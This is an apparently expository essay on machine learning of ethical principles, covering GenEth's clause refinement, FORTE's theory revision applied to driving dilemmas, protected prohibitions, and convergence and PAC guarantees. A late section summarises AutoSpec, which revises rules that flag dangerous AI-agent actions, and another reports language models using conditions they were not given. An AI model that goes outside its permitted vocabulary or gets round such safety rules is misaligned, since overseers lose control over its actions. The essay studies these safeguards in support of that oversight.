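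Esposito and colleagues explain that object identity does not reduce what a set of clauses can express, but one ordinary clause may become several. "A is wrong if A harms X and A breaks a promise to Y" becomes two clauses, one for two different people and one for a single person. A clause with five variables for people could become 52 clauses, because there are 52 ways to choose which variables refer to the same person. The two-person clause about promises is also no longer more general than the single-person clause, so to reach the single-person rule, a learner would have to start from "A harms X" and add a promise to X.

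### Raising one bound at a time

GenEth's language avoids this trouble. Its clauses are lists of lower bounds v = (v₁, …, vₙ), and a clause accepts a comparison x if x ≥ v. The Andersons say only that GenEth raises the bounds "systematically". The simplest such operator raises one bound by 1, as long as the bound stays within its duty's range. If every combination of differentials within the ranges counts as a possible comparison, this operator has all three properties.

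1. It is locally finite because a clause with n bounds has at most n refinements.
2. It is proper. Any comparison that meets the raised bounds also meets the old ones, so the new clause accepts nothing extra. It also rejects the comparison whose differentials are exactly v, which the old clause accepts.
3. It is complete. Suppose clause w is narrower than v. Clause w accepts the comparison whose differentials are exactly w, so v must accept that comparison too, which means that w ≥ v on every duty. Raising each vᵢ to wᵢ in steps of 1 therefore leads from v to w.

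The ranges from all six driving cases allow 18,225 clauses. Each has at most five refinements, and the most specific clause is 32 steps from the most general one.

Refining clauses in such small steps can still be slow. In the pedestrian example, the false clause required at least −1 on lane, −1 on autonomy and −3 on harm prevention, and the negative case was (0, 0, 2, 0, −2). With the ranges from all six cases, a program that replaced each false clause with all its one-step refinements would discard 400 clauses before it excluded that case.

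It is quicker to raise one bound just past the negative case's value. There are four ways to do this: requiring at least 1 on collision, on lane or on speed, or at least −1 on harm prevention. (Autonomy's bound cannot be raised this way because the negative case already has the maximum of 2.) Only the change to harm prevention still covers the case of the driver who moves into a clear lane, which scores 0 on the other three duties. The repair in the previous section was therefore the most general way to narrow this clause and still cover that case.

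The operator does not always determine which clause is added. For the hay bale case, GenEth could have added either "collision ≥ 1" or "harm prevention ≥ 1". Both are five steps from the most general clause, and no closer clause fits the first four verdicts and accepts this case.

### Whether ethical rules need relations

The drawback of this simplicity is that a GenEth clause can contain only duties and thresholds. Suppose a robot has promised Carla that it will wake her for her exercises, which hurt a little. In a second case, the robot made the promise to her brother Ben, and Carla doesn't know about it. In both cases, waking her is better by 2 on keeping promises and worse by 1 on preventing harm, so no clause about these two duties can distinguish the cases. Yet an ethicist might reasonably want the robot to wake Carla only in the first case, because there the promise was made to the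 person who would be hurt.

Anderson and Anderson argue that ethical principles do not need relations. They respond to two objections they attribute to Ross Quinlan, whose paper on FOIL, a program that learns first-order rules, discusses the shortcomings of fixed attributes. The first objection is that one must describe every object by the same fixed list of attributes. The Andersons reply that the ethicist can add features to GenEth's list. The second objection is that rules can only be functions of those attributes. They reply that ethical principles do seem expressible this way. They think factors such as time and probability affect the values of features and belong in whatever part of the system calculates those values.

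Their first reply works in Carla's case. GenEth would detect that two identical cases had opposite verdicts, and the ethicist could add a duty to keep promises to the person who would be harmed. The proof about raising bounds would still hold, with one more bound in each clause.

Work on translating relational problems into lists of attributes also supports the Andersons. LINUS, an earlier translation system, could not handle conditions that introduce a variable with several possible values, such as "someone the action harms" when the action harms three people. Lavrač and Flach overcame this limitation in *An Extended Transformation Approach to Inductive Logic Programming* (2001) by systematically constructing relational features. Their method applies wherever there is a clear notion of an individual, which in ethics could be a case. A program might therefore be able to suggest the missing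 feature to the ethicist.

But the new feature still depends on the relation, because someone, or some other program, has to work out who received the promise and who would be hurt. If they get this wrong, changing the principle's bounds is the wrong repair. The robot's explanations would also be worse. It could cite a high score on the new duty, but the clause would not contain the reason for that score, which is that the promise was Carla's own.

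The list of features could also become long. If an action can harm, help or deceive a person, or break a promise to them, two or more of these can happen to the same person in 11 combinations. GenEth would need a separate feature for each combination that mattered, and an ethicist would have to think of each one. A relational language could express all 11 with four relations and a shared variable.

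Muggleton and De Raedt say that many domains of expertise require first-order logic, but their clearest example is writing logic programs, which tells us little about ethics. Machine ethics itself offers little evidence that ethical rules require it. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) proposes inductive logic programming, which can learn relational rules, for an ethical chatbot. Yet the customer service rule that Dyoub and colleagues learned needs only properties of a single reply. One of these, relevance, is a relation between a reply and a question, but the facts given to the program already stated whether each reply was relevant. The Andersons recommend this division of labour.

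Some ethical theories fit that division less well. Kant's categorical imperative requires you to act only on maxims that you could will everyone to act on. A GenEth score could record whether a maxim passes this test, but all the ethical reasoning would take place before GenEth was given the case.

The Andersons are probably right that they can keep adding features until a principle fits the verdicts they have. Whether that is better than using relations depends on how often it matters who did what to whom, and six driving cases are too few to tell. The 1994 impossibility result does not settle the question, because it applies only to unrestricted clauses. For example, if a rule could have at most six conditions, each of limited size, van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng's earlier operator would have all three properties. A language with these limits could express the rule about Carla directly,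 but ethicists would have to record who made each promise and who was harmed, as well as the amount of harm.

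## How FORTE repairs a whole theory

Raising one bound is often enough to narrow a GenEth clause, but a theory with several clauses may need changes in more than one place, some to narrow it and others to widen it. Shapiro's system finds those places by questioning an oracle. FORTE (First-Order Revision of Theories from Examples) has to find them from the examples alone.

FORTE's task is to turn a roughly right theory into a "minimally revised" one that fits all the examples. The program makes small changes to the theory's wording and tries to make few of them, but Richards and Mooney do not build in a formal measure of how close the revised theory is to the original.

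The user can also restrict the search. A language bias forbids certain kinds of theory, such as recursive ones. The fundamental domain theory contains clauses that FORTE may use in proofs but not change. A revision verifier rejects any revision that breaks a rule of the domain, such as an equation with mismatched units in a model of a physical system.

### The search for the best repair

```
repeat
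    test the theory on every example
    list the places where a change might help
    for each place, from the highest potential to the lowest
        stop if its potential is below the best score so far
        try every suitable operator there
        score each result on all the examples and remember the best
    if the best revision raises accuracy, make it
until no revision raises accuracy
```

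The potential of a place is the largest number of answers that a change there could correct. Suppose a clause is used in the proofs of five negative examples, so its potential is 5. If adding a condition to it excludes all five but also makes the theory reject two positive examples, the revision scores 3. FORTE can then skip any place with a potential below 3, because no change there could score as high.

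If two revisions have the same score, FORTE chooses the one that leaves the smaller theory. Every round has to raise accuracy, which cannot go above 100%, so the process always ends. But it may end too early, because this kind of search, called hill climbing, stops at a "local maximum" when no single revision helps but two together would.

When a theory proves a negative example, FORTE treats every clause in the proof as a possible source of the error. In the earlier example of the robot and the painkiller, it would try narrowing both the harm clause and the notification clause. Without an oracle's answer about serious harm, it can only count how many examples each change corrects, and the two changes may well correct the same number.

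Failed proofs of positive examples are harder to diagnose. Suppose that A is B's sister if A is the daughter of some C and C is B's parent, and that A is C's daughter if A is female and C is A's parent. If the proof fails because C is not B's parent, that condition may be wrong, or an earlier condition may have supplied the wrong C. FORTE therefore marks "C is B's parent", "A is C's daughter", and the condition in the daughter clause that supplied C, "C is A's parent". It does not mark "A is female", which did not affect the choice of C.

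### Six operators

| Operator | Effect | What FORTE does |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule | narrows | Removes a clause |
| Add condition | narrows | Adds conditions until the clause accepts no negatives, then writes other narrowed versions of the original to recover any lost positives |
| Delete condition | widens | Removes conditions as long as this lets in no negatives |
| Add rule | widens | Keeps the clause, strips a copy down to its essential conditions, then narrows the copy |
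| Identification | widens | Uses two existing clauses to write a new definition of an intermediate concept |
| Absorption | widens | Replaces some of a clause's conditions with an intermediate concept that covers them |

Adding and deleting clauses and conditions would be enough to turn any theory into any other, but Richards and Mooney's operators often make several of these changes at once, which helps FORTE avoid local maxima.

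Absorption and identification matter only in layered theories. Suppose that a care robot has these clauses:

- notify the overseer ← the patient refuses help, misses a dose and cannot do without the drug
- serious harm is likely ← the patient misses a dose and cannot do without the drug
- serious harm is likely ← the patient has fallen

A patient refuses help after a fall, and the ethicist says the robot should notify the overseer, but the theory cannot prove this. The last two conditions of the first clause are also a definition of serious harm, so absorption rewrites the clause as "notify the overseer if the patient refuses help and serious harm is likely". The clause about falls, which also defines serious harm, can then be used to prove that the robot should notify the overseer.

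Identification works in the opposite direction. Suppose one clause for notifying the overseer applies if the patient refuses help and serious harm is likely, and another applies if the patient refuses help and has fallen. If a different rule fails because the theory cannot prove that serious harm is likely after a fall, identification compares these two clauses and proposes that serious harm is likely if the patient has fallen.

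That guess is reasonable, but it is based only on the form of the clauses. If the second clause had been "refuses help and has asked for the overseer", identification could produce a definition in which asking for the overseer makes serious harm likely. FORTE would adopt this definition if it raised accuracy more than any other revision.

### Finding conditions that work only together

When FORTE adds conditions one at a time, it can miss a clause whose new conditions narrow it only together, as the operator in the previous section did. In Richards and Mooney's example, Christopher is Colin's grandfather but not Arthur's. No single condition separates the two cases, because both Colin and Arthur have parents, neither has children and neither is married. The clause needs two conditions at once, that Christopher is someone's parent and that this person is Colin's parent.

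Relational pathfinding finds such combinations. It treats people as points and relations as links between them, starts from the people in a positive example, and follows links outwards until the trails meet. To learn what an uncle is from Arthur and his niece Charlotte, FORTE proceeds as follows:

1. From Arthur, it reaches his parents, Christopher and Penelope.
2. From Charlotte, it reaches her parents, Victoria and James.
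3. From Arthur's parents, it reaches their other child, Victoria, where the trails meet.
4. It replaces the names with variables: X is Y's uncle ← Z is a parent of X, Z is a parent of W, W is a parent of Y.

Ordinary hill climbing then adds the condition that X is male. In a larger family, the rule would still need a condition to prevent X and W from being the same person, which would make a man the uncle of his own children.

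### Damaged theories and students' programs

Richards and Mooney tested FORTE on an invented family of 86 people in five generations. The data contained 744 positive and 1,488 negative examples of twelve relationships, such as aunt and nephew. They randomly damaged a correct theory of 15 clauses, for instance by deleting conditions or changing variables.

FORTE revised five damaged theories that had an average of 3.6 errors each and an average accuracy of 91.65% before revision. At every training set size, revising these theories gave significantly better results on new examples than running FORTE from an empty theory. Since FORTE did the learning in both cases, the difference came from the initial clauses.

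The advantage of revising a theory over learning one from scratch shrinks as the initial theory gets worse or the number of training examples grows. With 50 examples, revision did better even when the theory had eight errors. With 100, revision did better with up to six errors, but learning from scratch did better with eight, which may affect half of the clauses.

This pattern favours theory revision in ethics, where verdicts are scarce. GenEth's six driving cases supply only 12 examples, including the reversals. However, nobody can count the errors in an ethical theory beforehand. Experts' mistakes are also unlikely to resemble randomly introduced errors, because an expert who misunderstands a concept may misuse it in every clause.

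FORTE got stuck at a local maximum in only nine of more than 1,300 runs, and each time the final theory still classified more than 98% of its training examples correctly. Relational pathfinding had a larger effect, raising accuracy by up to 20 percentage points when FORTE started without a theory.

Mooney's *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* reports tests of EITHER, FORTE's propositional predecessor, on rules from real experts. With 100 training examples, EITHER raised the accuracy of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases and recognizing promoters, a type of DNA sequence, by 30 percentage points. Before revision, the promoter rules rejected all 106 examples, half of which were positive, so a theory can be worth revising even if it misses every positive case.

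Strict clauses still did relatively poorly on promoters, because being a promoter depends partly on having enough of several features, no matter which. An ethical principle could be like this too. "Preferable if it is better on at least three of the five duties" would need ten separate strict clauses. Paul Baffes and Mooney's later system NEITHER can express such a rule as a single clause.

To test FORTE on human errors, Richards and Mooney asked students to hand in their first attempts at short Prolog programs before running them. They collected 23 different faulty programs, with errors ranging from typing mistakes to complete misunderstandings of recursion.

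| Task | Faulty programs | Training examples | Average repair time | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a path through a network | 4 | 121 | 87 seconds | all |
| Insert an element into a list | 9 | 35 | 82 seconds | all |
| Sort a list by merging | 10 | 60 | 199 seconds | all |

Richards and Mooney acknowledge that the repairs themselves are unsurprising, because FORTE could write all three programs from scratch with the same examples. They were impressed by how much of the students' work it kept. One student's path program correctly counted a single link as a path, but another clause had the link backwards. A third clause built longer paths by adding a link at each end of a shorter one. Without the backwards clause, the program would find only paths with an odd number of links. FORTE replaced that clause with one for paths of two links, from which the third clause can build all the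 longer even-length paths. FORTE kept the student's unusual method of adding links at both ends, although a textbook solution adds them at only one.

An ethicist who had written a code of rules would probably want it treated the same way. Mooney points out that revision keeps the original theory's intermediate terms and explanatory structure, so the revised theory's conclusions are easier to explain than those of a theory learned from scratch.

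A term can survive a revision but change its meaning, as A3's definition of a part-time student showed. When FORTE repaired a program for reversing lists, it also had to repair the definition of "append", the operation that joins two lists. The repaired definition works only if the second list has exactly one element. The reversing program always uses a one-element second list, so it gives the right answers, but another program that relied on this definition would fail.

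### Repairing GenEth's principle when the hay bale arrives

Richards and Mooney never ran FORTE on ethical cases, but its method is simple enough to apply by hand. After three driving cases, GenEth's principle has two clauses:

- lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1
- lane ≥ 1

In Case 4, with the hay bale, the ethicist says the car should take control. In the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm prevention, the positive case is (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) and its negative is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). The first clause wrongly accepts the negative, and neither clause accepts the positive. The principle therefore correctly classifies six of the eight comparisons so far.

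Several revisions are possible:

| Revision | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first clause | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Add "collision ≥ 0" to the first clause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add "harm prevention ≥ −3" to the first clause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop the autonomy condition | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Add the clause "collision ≥ 1" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the clause "harm prevention ≥ 1" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

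Deleting the first clause would lose the clear-lane and hospital verdicts, and dropping its autonomy condition would turn both into ties. Adding a condition excludes the new negative case without losing any correct verdict, and it enlarges the principle less than adding a clause, so FORTE would do that first. Adding a condition to an existing clause cannot make it accept the new positive case, so FORTE has to add a clause in the next round.

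The table below shows four of the resulting principles. They all fit the first four verdicts but give different verdicts on a driver about to scrape a traffic cone on an empty road. Leaving this driver alone is worse by 1 on collision and better by 2 on autonomy, which gives (−1, 0, 2, 0, 0). The last column shows each principle's verdict in Case 6, where a person is in front of the car.

| Condition added to the first clause | New clause | Traffic cone | Pedestrian |
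|---|---|---|---|
| collision ≥ 0 | collision ≥ 1 | take control | leave alone |
| collision ≥ 0 | harm prevention ≥ 1 | no ranking | tie |
| harm prevention ≥ −3 | collision ≥ 1 | tie | leave alone |
| harm prevention ≥ −3 | harm prevention ≥ 1 | leave alone | tie |

"No ranking" means the principle accepts neither direction of the comparison. The third row is the principle Anderson and Anderson report for GenEth.

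FORTE's preference for smaller theories does not help choose among the four principles, because each has three clauses and five conditions. If the bounds can vary, there are more principles of this size. The added condition could be "collision ≥ 0" or a bound of −3, −2, −1 or 0 on harm prevention. The new clause could be "collision ≥ 1" or a bound of 1, 2, 3 or 4 on harm prevention. That makes 25 principles of the same size that fit the four verdicts. In the pedestrian case, four of them would favor taking control, nine would favor leaving the driver alone, and the other 12 would give a tie or no ranking.

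Revision therefore keeps the parts of the principle that still work, such as the clause about staying in lane, but it constrains the choice among new parts no more than GenEth does. That choice would depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program tried the duties.

### Rules that the program may not change

FORTE can protect part of a theory from revision to speed up the search and to keep definitions that are known to be right. In ethics, the protected part could contain fixed prohibitions, so that no set of training verdicts could remove them.

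Protecting a clause guarantees that a GenEth principle will always accept certain comparisons, because each clause states a sufficient reason for preferring an action. But FORTE can always add another clause that accepts comparisons the existing clauses reject, so protection cannot guarantee that the principle will reject any comparison.

A prohibition needs a layer above the principle. Suppose that the car may choose one action over another only if

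- the principle ranks it as preferable; and
- it is no more than 1 worse on harm prevention.

If FORTE may revise the principle but not this rule, no revision can make the car choose an action that is worse by 2 on harm prevention. A revision verifier could also prevent this by rejecting any principle that ranks such an action as preferable.

This prohibition would have helped with the hay bale. It blocks the negative case, which scores −4 on harm prevention, so only the positive case would need a repair. It also blocks leaving the driver alone in the pedestrian case. The car would take control if the new clause were "harm prevention ≥ 1", but would have no ranking if it were "collision ≥ 1". Having no ranking is still a problem, but it is better than a definite preference for hitting someone.

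The same prohibition would be wrong in a hospital. In MedEthEx, the ethicists accept a patient's religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic, although accepting it scores 4 points worse on avoiding harm. If FORTE were not allowed to change the rule about harm, it could not fit this verdict by changing the rest of the theory. It would stop with the case still misclassified, and the ethicists could at least see that their verdict conflicts with their prohibition.

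Protecting a mistaken clause can also lead FORTE to change the wrong one. If the robot's clause "serious harm is likely if the patient misses a dose" were protected, FORTE would have to correct the painkiller case by changing the notification clause. The robot would then behave correctly in that case, but for the wrong reason. Prohibitions on particular actions are probably safer to protect than definitions of concepts such as harm, because a wrong definition can affect every rule that uses it.

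### Faster search and safety rules for AI agents

Other programs of FORTE's time also revised first-order theories. *Revising Relational Domain Theories* (Wogulis, 1991) introduced AUDREY, which adds, removes and generalizes clauses. Richards and Mooney consider its range of revisions more limited than FORTE's, partly because it assumes a single fault when it widens a theory. That assumption fails in the hay bale example, where one verdict exposed two faults.

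FORTE's weakness is speed. Its running time grows at most with the square of the number of examples, but exponentially with the size of the initial theory. A later version saves time by making some choices at random. On rules about which professor advises which student, it randomly picked one place to narrow and one to widen in each round, and ran more than ten times faster with no loss of accuracy. Choosing conditions at random made it slower, because it added more of them than it needed. Random choices would be awkward in ethics, since two runs on the same verdicts could produce different principles.

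*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies theory revision to the safety of AI agents, which are language models that can run code or control robots. Experts write rules for blocking dangerous actions, and people label recordings of what agents did as safe or unsafe. AutoSpec then revises the rules to match the labels. It can add or drop a condition, add an exception, or add a new rule, but it doesn't change the part of each rule that determines which actions the rule checks.

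In one example, a rule flags every network call, including those made by harmless software installers. AutoSpec adds an exception for installers. It then finds that the rule misses a script that steals passwords in another way, and adds a second rule for code that reads credentials and contacts an outside computer. An inductive logic programming system suggests which conditions to use. Like FORTE, AutoSpec scores each revision on all the labelled examples. It uses the number of rules as the last tie-breaker.

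| Setting | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe recordings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Experts' original | 31 | 1 |
| Running code | Revised by AutoSpec | 2 | 0 |
| Household robots | Experts' original | 0 | 35 |
| Household robots | Revised by AutoSpec | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules were too broad in one setting and too narrow in the other, and AutoSpec improved both. Ma and colleagues say they tested the revised rules on separate recordings. However, the household results cover all 52 unsafe recordings in that data set, so they may overstate how well the rules would work on new cases. AutoSpec also guarantees only a local maximum, where no single further edit would improve the score.

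### Language models that propose repairs

In AutoSpec, a logic program helps revise rules for language models. In other recent projects, a language model does the revising and a logic program checks the result.

The simplest way to do this is to report errors back to the model. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for answering questions about images. If a rule has a syntax error, the model receives the error message. If the rules give a wrong answer, the model receives that answer and the correct one, and has to find the fault in the rules itself.

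*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a logic solver to find contradictions among a model's answers to related questions. The model first tries changing or weakening its latest answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. Applying this order to ethicists' verdicts would mean revising the newest verdict first. FORTE and GenEth instead treat every verdict as fixed and change the principle.

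It is harder to decide how far a repair should reach. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) gives the example of a theory that predicts that all birds fly and an observed penguin that does not. One could make an exception for that penguin, for all penguins or for all birds. With the first exception, the theory would still wrongly predict that other penguins fly, while the last would give up correct predictions about sparrows.

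Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez built 336 test tasks from a database about genes. In 36 of them, a model has to add an exception that removes one prediction and keeps all the others. The other 300 ask for a missing fact or rule. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two styles of prompt. Two models solved every task with both prompt styles. The other four failed 1,054 times in total. In 1,018 of these failures, the model either gave no acceptable answer or ran out of space. No acceptable exception damaged another prediction.

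These scores show less than they seem to, because simple symbolic programs also solved all 336 tasks. A solver can pass with an exception that applies only to the one observed individual. Cooper and colleagues are therefore developing a stricter test, in which the exception must also cover certain other cases without covering the rest.

GenEth's repair for the hay bale has the same fault as the exception for one penguin. The repaired clause requires at least −3 on harm prevention, which excludes only comparisons with the lowest possible score, −4, so it still accepts the pedestrian's negative case. An ethicist could prevent this by accompanying each verdict with another case whose verdict should also change and one whose verdict should not.

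In ALBI, a language model proposes theories and Prolog tests them. ALBI builds a theory from scratch, whereas FORTE revises an existing one. When a proposed theory accepts some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI "locks" its useful clauses and looks for others to cover the remaining examples. This saves work, but the locked clauses have only passed a test on the available examples, while FORTE's protected clauses are ones a person has chosen to trust.

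Benterki and colleagues also found that the models did not keep to the conditions they were given. In one task, a model used "is not equal to", which was not on the list, and found a solution in four rounds, while Popper needed 26 without that condition. This is helpful in a puzzle, but in an ethical theory it could mean that a program introduces a consideration that no ethicist has approved. A verifier would therefore have to check the vocabulary of each revision as well as its verdicts.

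Language models have one advantage over FORTE in the hay bale case. FORTE treats "collision" and "harm prevention" as interchangeable labels, so it has no basis for choosing among the 25 principles. ALBI needed fewer rounds when the labels were meaningful words, which suggests that its models used the meanings. A language model would probably rank harm to the driver above damage to the car and propose a clause about harm. But that judgment would come from the model rather than the ethicists' verdicts, so the ethicists would still have to approve it.

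## When learning is guaranteed to converge

FORTE always stops, but its final theory may still get some examples wrong, and there is no proof that its theories would converge as new examples arrived. Shapiro's system, by contrast, is guaranteed under certain conditions to eventually reach a correct theory and keep it.

### Identification in the limit

This standard of success comes from E. Mark Gold, whose 1967 abstract on learning languages appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. Gold imagined a learner that receives one piece of information about an unknown language at each step, guesses which language it is, and continues forever. A class of languages is learnable if there is one algorithm that, for any language in the class, settles on the same correct guess after some finite time. The definition does not limit how long this takes, and the learner need not know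 that it has happened.

Gold compared two sources of information. A "text" lists only strings that belong to the language, while an "informant" also identifies strings that do not. He found that a learner with an informant can succeed even on the broad class of context-sensitive languages. With only a text, no algorithm succeeds on all the regular languages, which are much simpler, partly because a text never contradicts a guess that is too general. GenEth is in a better position because each verdict also supplies a reversed case that the principle must reject.

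Shapiro proved that his algorithm identifies in the limit any model in "a family of complexity classes". The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The language can express a correct theory.
- The oracle's answers and all the recorded facts are true.
- Every wrong theory eventually meets a fact that contradicts it.
- The refinement operator is complete.
- The correct theory can prove each true fact within a computable number of steps, fixed in advance.

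The limit on proofs is necessary because the learner could otherwise search forever for a proof of some fact from its theory. The limit lets it stop after the allowed number of steps and treat the fact as unproved. Gold's framework is still in use, and *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) likewise separates functions that a program can compute for every input from those it can compute only for some.

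### Why the argument works

Kawasaki and colleagues give a simple procedure by Philip Laird that shows why such a learner succeeds. The learner keeps candidate theories in a queue and starts with the most general one. When the current theory gets a recorded example wrong, the learner discards that theory and takes the next one from the queue. If the discarded theory accepted every positive example but also accepted a negative one, the learner also adds all the theory's refinements to the end of the queue. If the theory rejected a positive example, the learner ignores its refinements because they would reject that example too.

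Since refinement is complete, a finite chain of refinements leads from the most general theory to a correct one. Every theory on this chain is at least as general as the correct one, so it accepts all the positive examples. The learner can therefore discard a theory on the chain only for accepting a negative example, and it then adds that theory's refinements to the queue.

Each theory has finitely many refinements, so only finitely many candidates are ahead of the correct theory when it joins the queue. Every wrong one among them eventually conflicts with an example. The learner therefore reaches a correct theory after finitely many mistakes, and no true example can make it abandon that theory. It cannot detect that it has reached a correct theory, because a wrong theory that no example has yet contradicted also fits all the examples seen so far.

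GenEth's rules easily meet the two technical conditions, because raising one bound at a time is a complete way to refine a clause and every proof is one clause deep. For relational rules, Shapiro's general operator fails the refinement condition because of a gap that van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng found in it. The remaining conditions depend on ethicists and on ethics itself.

### Guarantees with a number attached

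A guarantee that holds only in the limit is of little use to someone who must program a car from six verdicts. According to Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, Gold's definition was popular until Leslie Valiant introduced another in the 1980s, and the limitations of Gold's definition help explain the design of Valiant's. In Valiant's model, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, cases arrive at random from a fixed probability distribution. The learner's error is the probability that it misclassifies another case from the same distribution. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε.

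For a finite language, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of cases. A principle with an error above ε fits m random verdicts with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the language contains |H| principles, the probability that any of the bad ones fits all m verdicts is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The final ranges in the driving example allow 18,225 clauses, and therefore at most 18,225⁵ principles with up to five clauses. If a principle of this size fits 521 random verdicts, we can be 95% confident that its error is at most 10%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 39 more verdicts, but lowering the error limit to 1% at 95% confidence takes 5,205 in total.

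Six random verdicts are weak evidence for a principle. If a single principle written down in advance fitted all six, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error was below about 39%. GenEth chose its principle after receiving the verdicts, which makes the evidence even weaker.

A bound based on the number of principles in the language is poor when that number is very large. Haussler's *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986) instead uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of cases on which the language allows every possible pattern of answers. For rules that accept a range of sizes, such as "between 5 and 12", the dimension is 2, because no such rule can accept the smallest and largest of three sizes and reject the middle one.

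The VC dimension is much higher for GenEth's language if the number of clauses is unlimited. With five duties and differentials from −2 to 2, there are 381 combinations whose differentials add up to zero. No combination in this set scores at least as high as another on every duty, so a principle can accept any selection of them and reject the rest. The dimension is exactly 381, and the number of verdicts needed for a PAC guarantee rises with it.

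A PAC guarantee holds for any distribution of cases, but the training cases must be drawn from the distribution the system will face in operation. Ethicists choose cases because they are instructive rather than at random, so the guarantee does not apply to principles learned from them. Even when it does apply, it limits only the average error. If fewer than 1% of a car's decisions involve a pedestrian, a principle with an error rate of 1% could be wrong in every one of those decisions.

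### Learning by asking questions

A learner that can choose its own questions often needs fewer answers. In a model that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, the learner can ask about a single example (a membership query) or ask whether a whole theory is correct (an equivalence query). If the theory is wrong, the oracle must supply a counterexample. Khardon explains in *Learning Function-Free Horn Expressions* how Angluin, Frazier and Pitt used these queries to learn propositional Horn rules exactly and in polynomial time.

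Suppose the correct rule is that a robot should notify the overseer if a patient refuses a drug and cannot do without it. An example is a list of everything that is true in a situation, and it is negative if the situation breaks the rule. In two negative examples, the patient refuses the drug and cannot do without it, and the robot does not notify anyone. The patient is awake in the first example and has a visitor in the second.

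The learner keeps only what the two situations share, which is that the patient refuses the drug and cannot do without it. It then queries the oracle on whether this shorter description also breaks the rule. When the oracle confirms this, the learner has found the rule's conditions. It tries every feature missing from the description as a possible conclusion, and later positive examples eliminate the wrong ones, such as "the patient is awake".

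Khardon extends the method to relational rules without function symbols. The number of queries remains polynomial in the number of relations and clauses, but his upper bound includes the factor k³ᵏ, where k is the number of variables in a clause. With three variables, this factor is 19,683.

A similar method works for GenEth's clauses. If its published driving principle were correct, the learner could start from any comparison that the principle accepts, lower one differential at a time, and ask whether the action is still at least as good as the alternative. It would find the bounds of one clause in at most 18 questions by halving the range with each question. Learning the whole principle would take at most 90 of these questions and six equivalence queries.

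These questions would also have tested GenEth's lane clause severely. One would be whether it is acceptable to gain 1 on lane-keeping while losing 4 on collision, speed and harm prevention and 2 on autonomy. This trade is acceptable under the published clause, but an ethicist would presumably reject it at once.

Equivalence queries are hard to answer in ethics. Jha and Seshia's *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* gives a framework for systems that learn programs by querying an oracle, but those programs have to satisfy a formal specification, and ethicists have no such specification to check a principle against. They could look for counterexamples or test the principle on random cases, but random testing again gives only a PAC guarantee.

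### Is there a fixed answer to find?

Gold's learner receives information about a language that stays the same throughout learning. Whether verdicts give information about anything that stable depends on what ethical judgments are about.

Moral realists hold that some actions are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, ethicists' verdicts are evidence about moral facts, much as measurements are evidence about physical ones. A learner that converged after learning from true verdicts would have found the truth about the cases its language can describe. But if ethicists all shared a mistake, the learner would converge just as reliably on a principle that contained it.

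A constructivist holds that the right principles are those that a suitable process of reasoning would produce. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons relate their work to a procedure John Rawls proposed in 1951. One generalizes from intuitions about particular cases, tests the resulting principle on further cases, and repeats until the principle agrees with intuition. If people may also change a verdict when they see which principle it leads to, the learner's guesses affect the verdicts it has to fit. Shapiro's theorem does not cover this. Someone would have to show separately that the revisions end, and if the final principle depends on which cases came up early, there may be several "right" principles.

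The consensus reading is closest to the Andersons' actual method. On this reading, learning converges when the principle predicts the verdicts ethicists agree on. This requires no view about moral facts, but it makes learning a form of imitation. *Machine Ethics* (2023) criticizes this approach in its analysis of the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's choices in driving dilemmas.

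Consensus also does not cover every case. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists do not currently agree. A correct principle would therefore have to give no answer in disputed cases, but in Shapiro's framework every observable statement is either true or false. GenEth cannot record a dispute, or even a tie, because each case must have a preferable action. Its principle for driving still answers every comparison, either with a preference or by treating the actions as equal.

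The consensus reading is probably the easiest to defend for a machine in use today, since people can at least check what ethicists agree on. But it covers only what they agree on "at present". If the consensus changes, some recorded verdicts become false, and the learner has to start converging on a different principle.

### How many cases it takes

Even if there is a fixed answer, the cases must be sufficient to determine it. Five duties with integer differentials from −2 to 2 give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Excluding the one in which all differentials are zero, and counting each comparison and its reversal as one, leaves 1,562 comparisons to judge. If ethicists judged all of these correctly, any principle that fitted their verdicts would be right about every comparison in which one action is preferable.

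Learning can converge much sooner if the cases are well chosen. Suppose lane-keeping has absolute priority, so the correct principle is "lane ≥ 1". One verdict is then enough to learn it. If an action is preferable even when it is only 1 better on lane-keeping and 2 worse on everything else, then so is every other action that is better on lane-keeping.

Now suppose that all five duties count equally, so an action is preferable if its differentials add up to at least 1. This rule is just as easy to state, but there are 365 combinations that add up to exactly 1. A clause that accepts one of these must have that combination as its lower bounds, because lowering any bound would make the clause accept a combination that adds up to 0. The principle therefore needs 365 clauses.

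It also needs 365 verdicts. A verdict on one comparison settles another only if the other is at least as high on every duty. No correct verdict on any other comparison can settle one of these 365, so each needs its own. Together, the 365 verdicts settle every comparison except the ties.

The six driving verdicts all fit a principle that counts autonomy half as much as the other duties. They do not fit one that weights all duties equally, because Cases 2 and 6 then both add up to 0. Learning the first principle on the same grid takes 233 verdicts.

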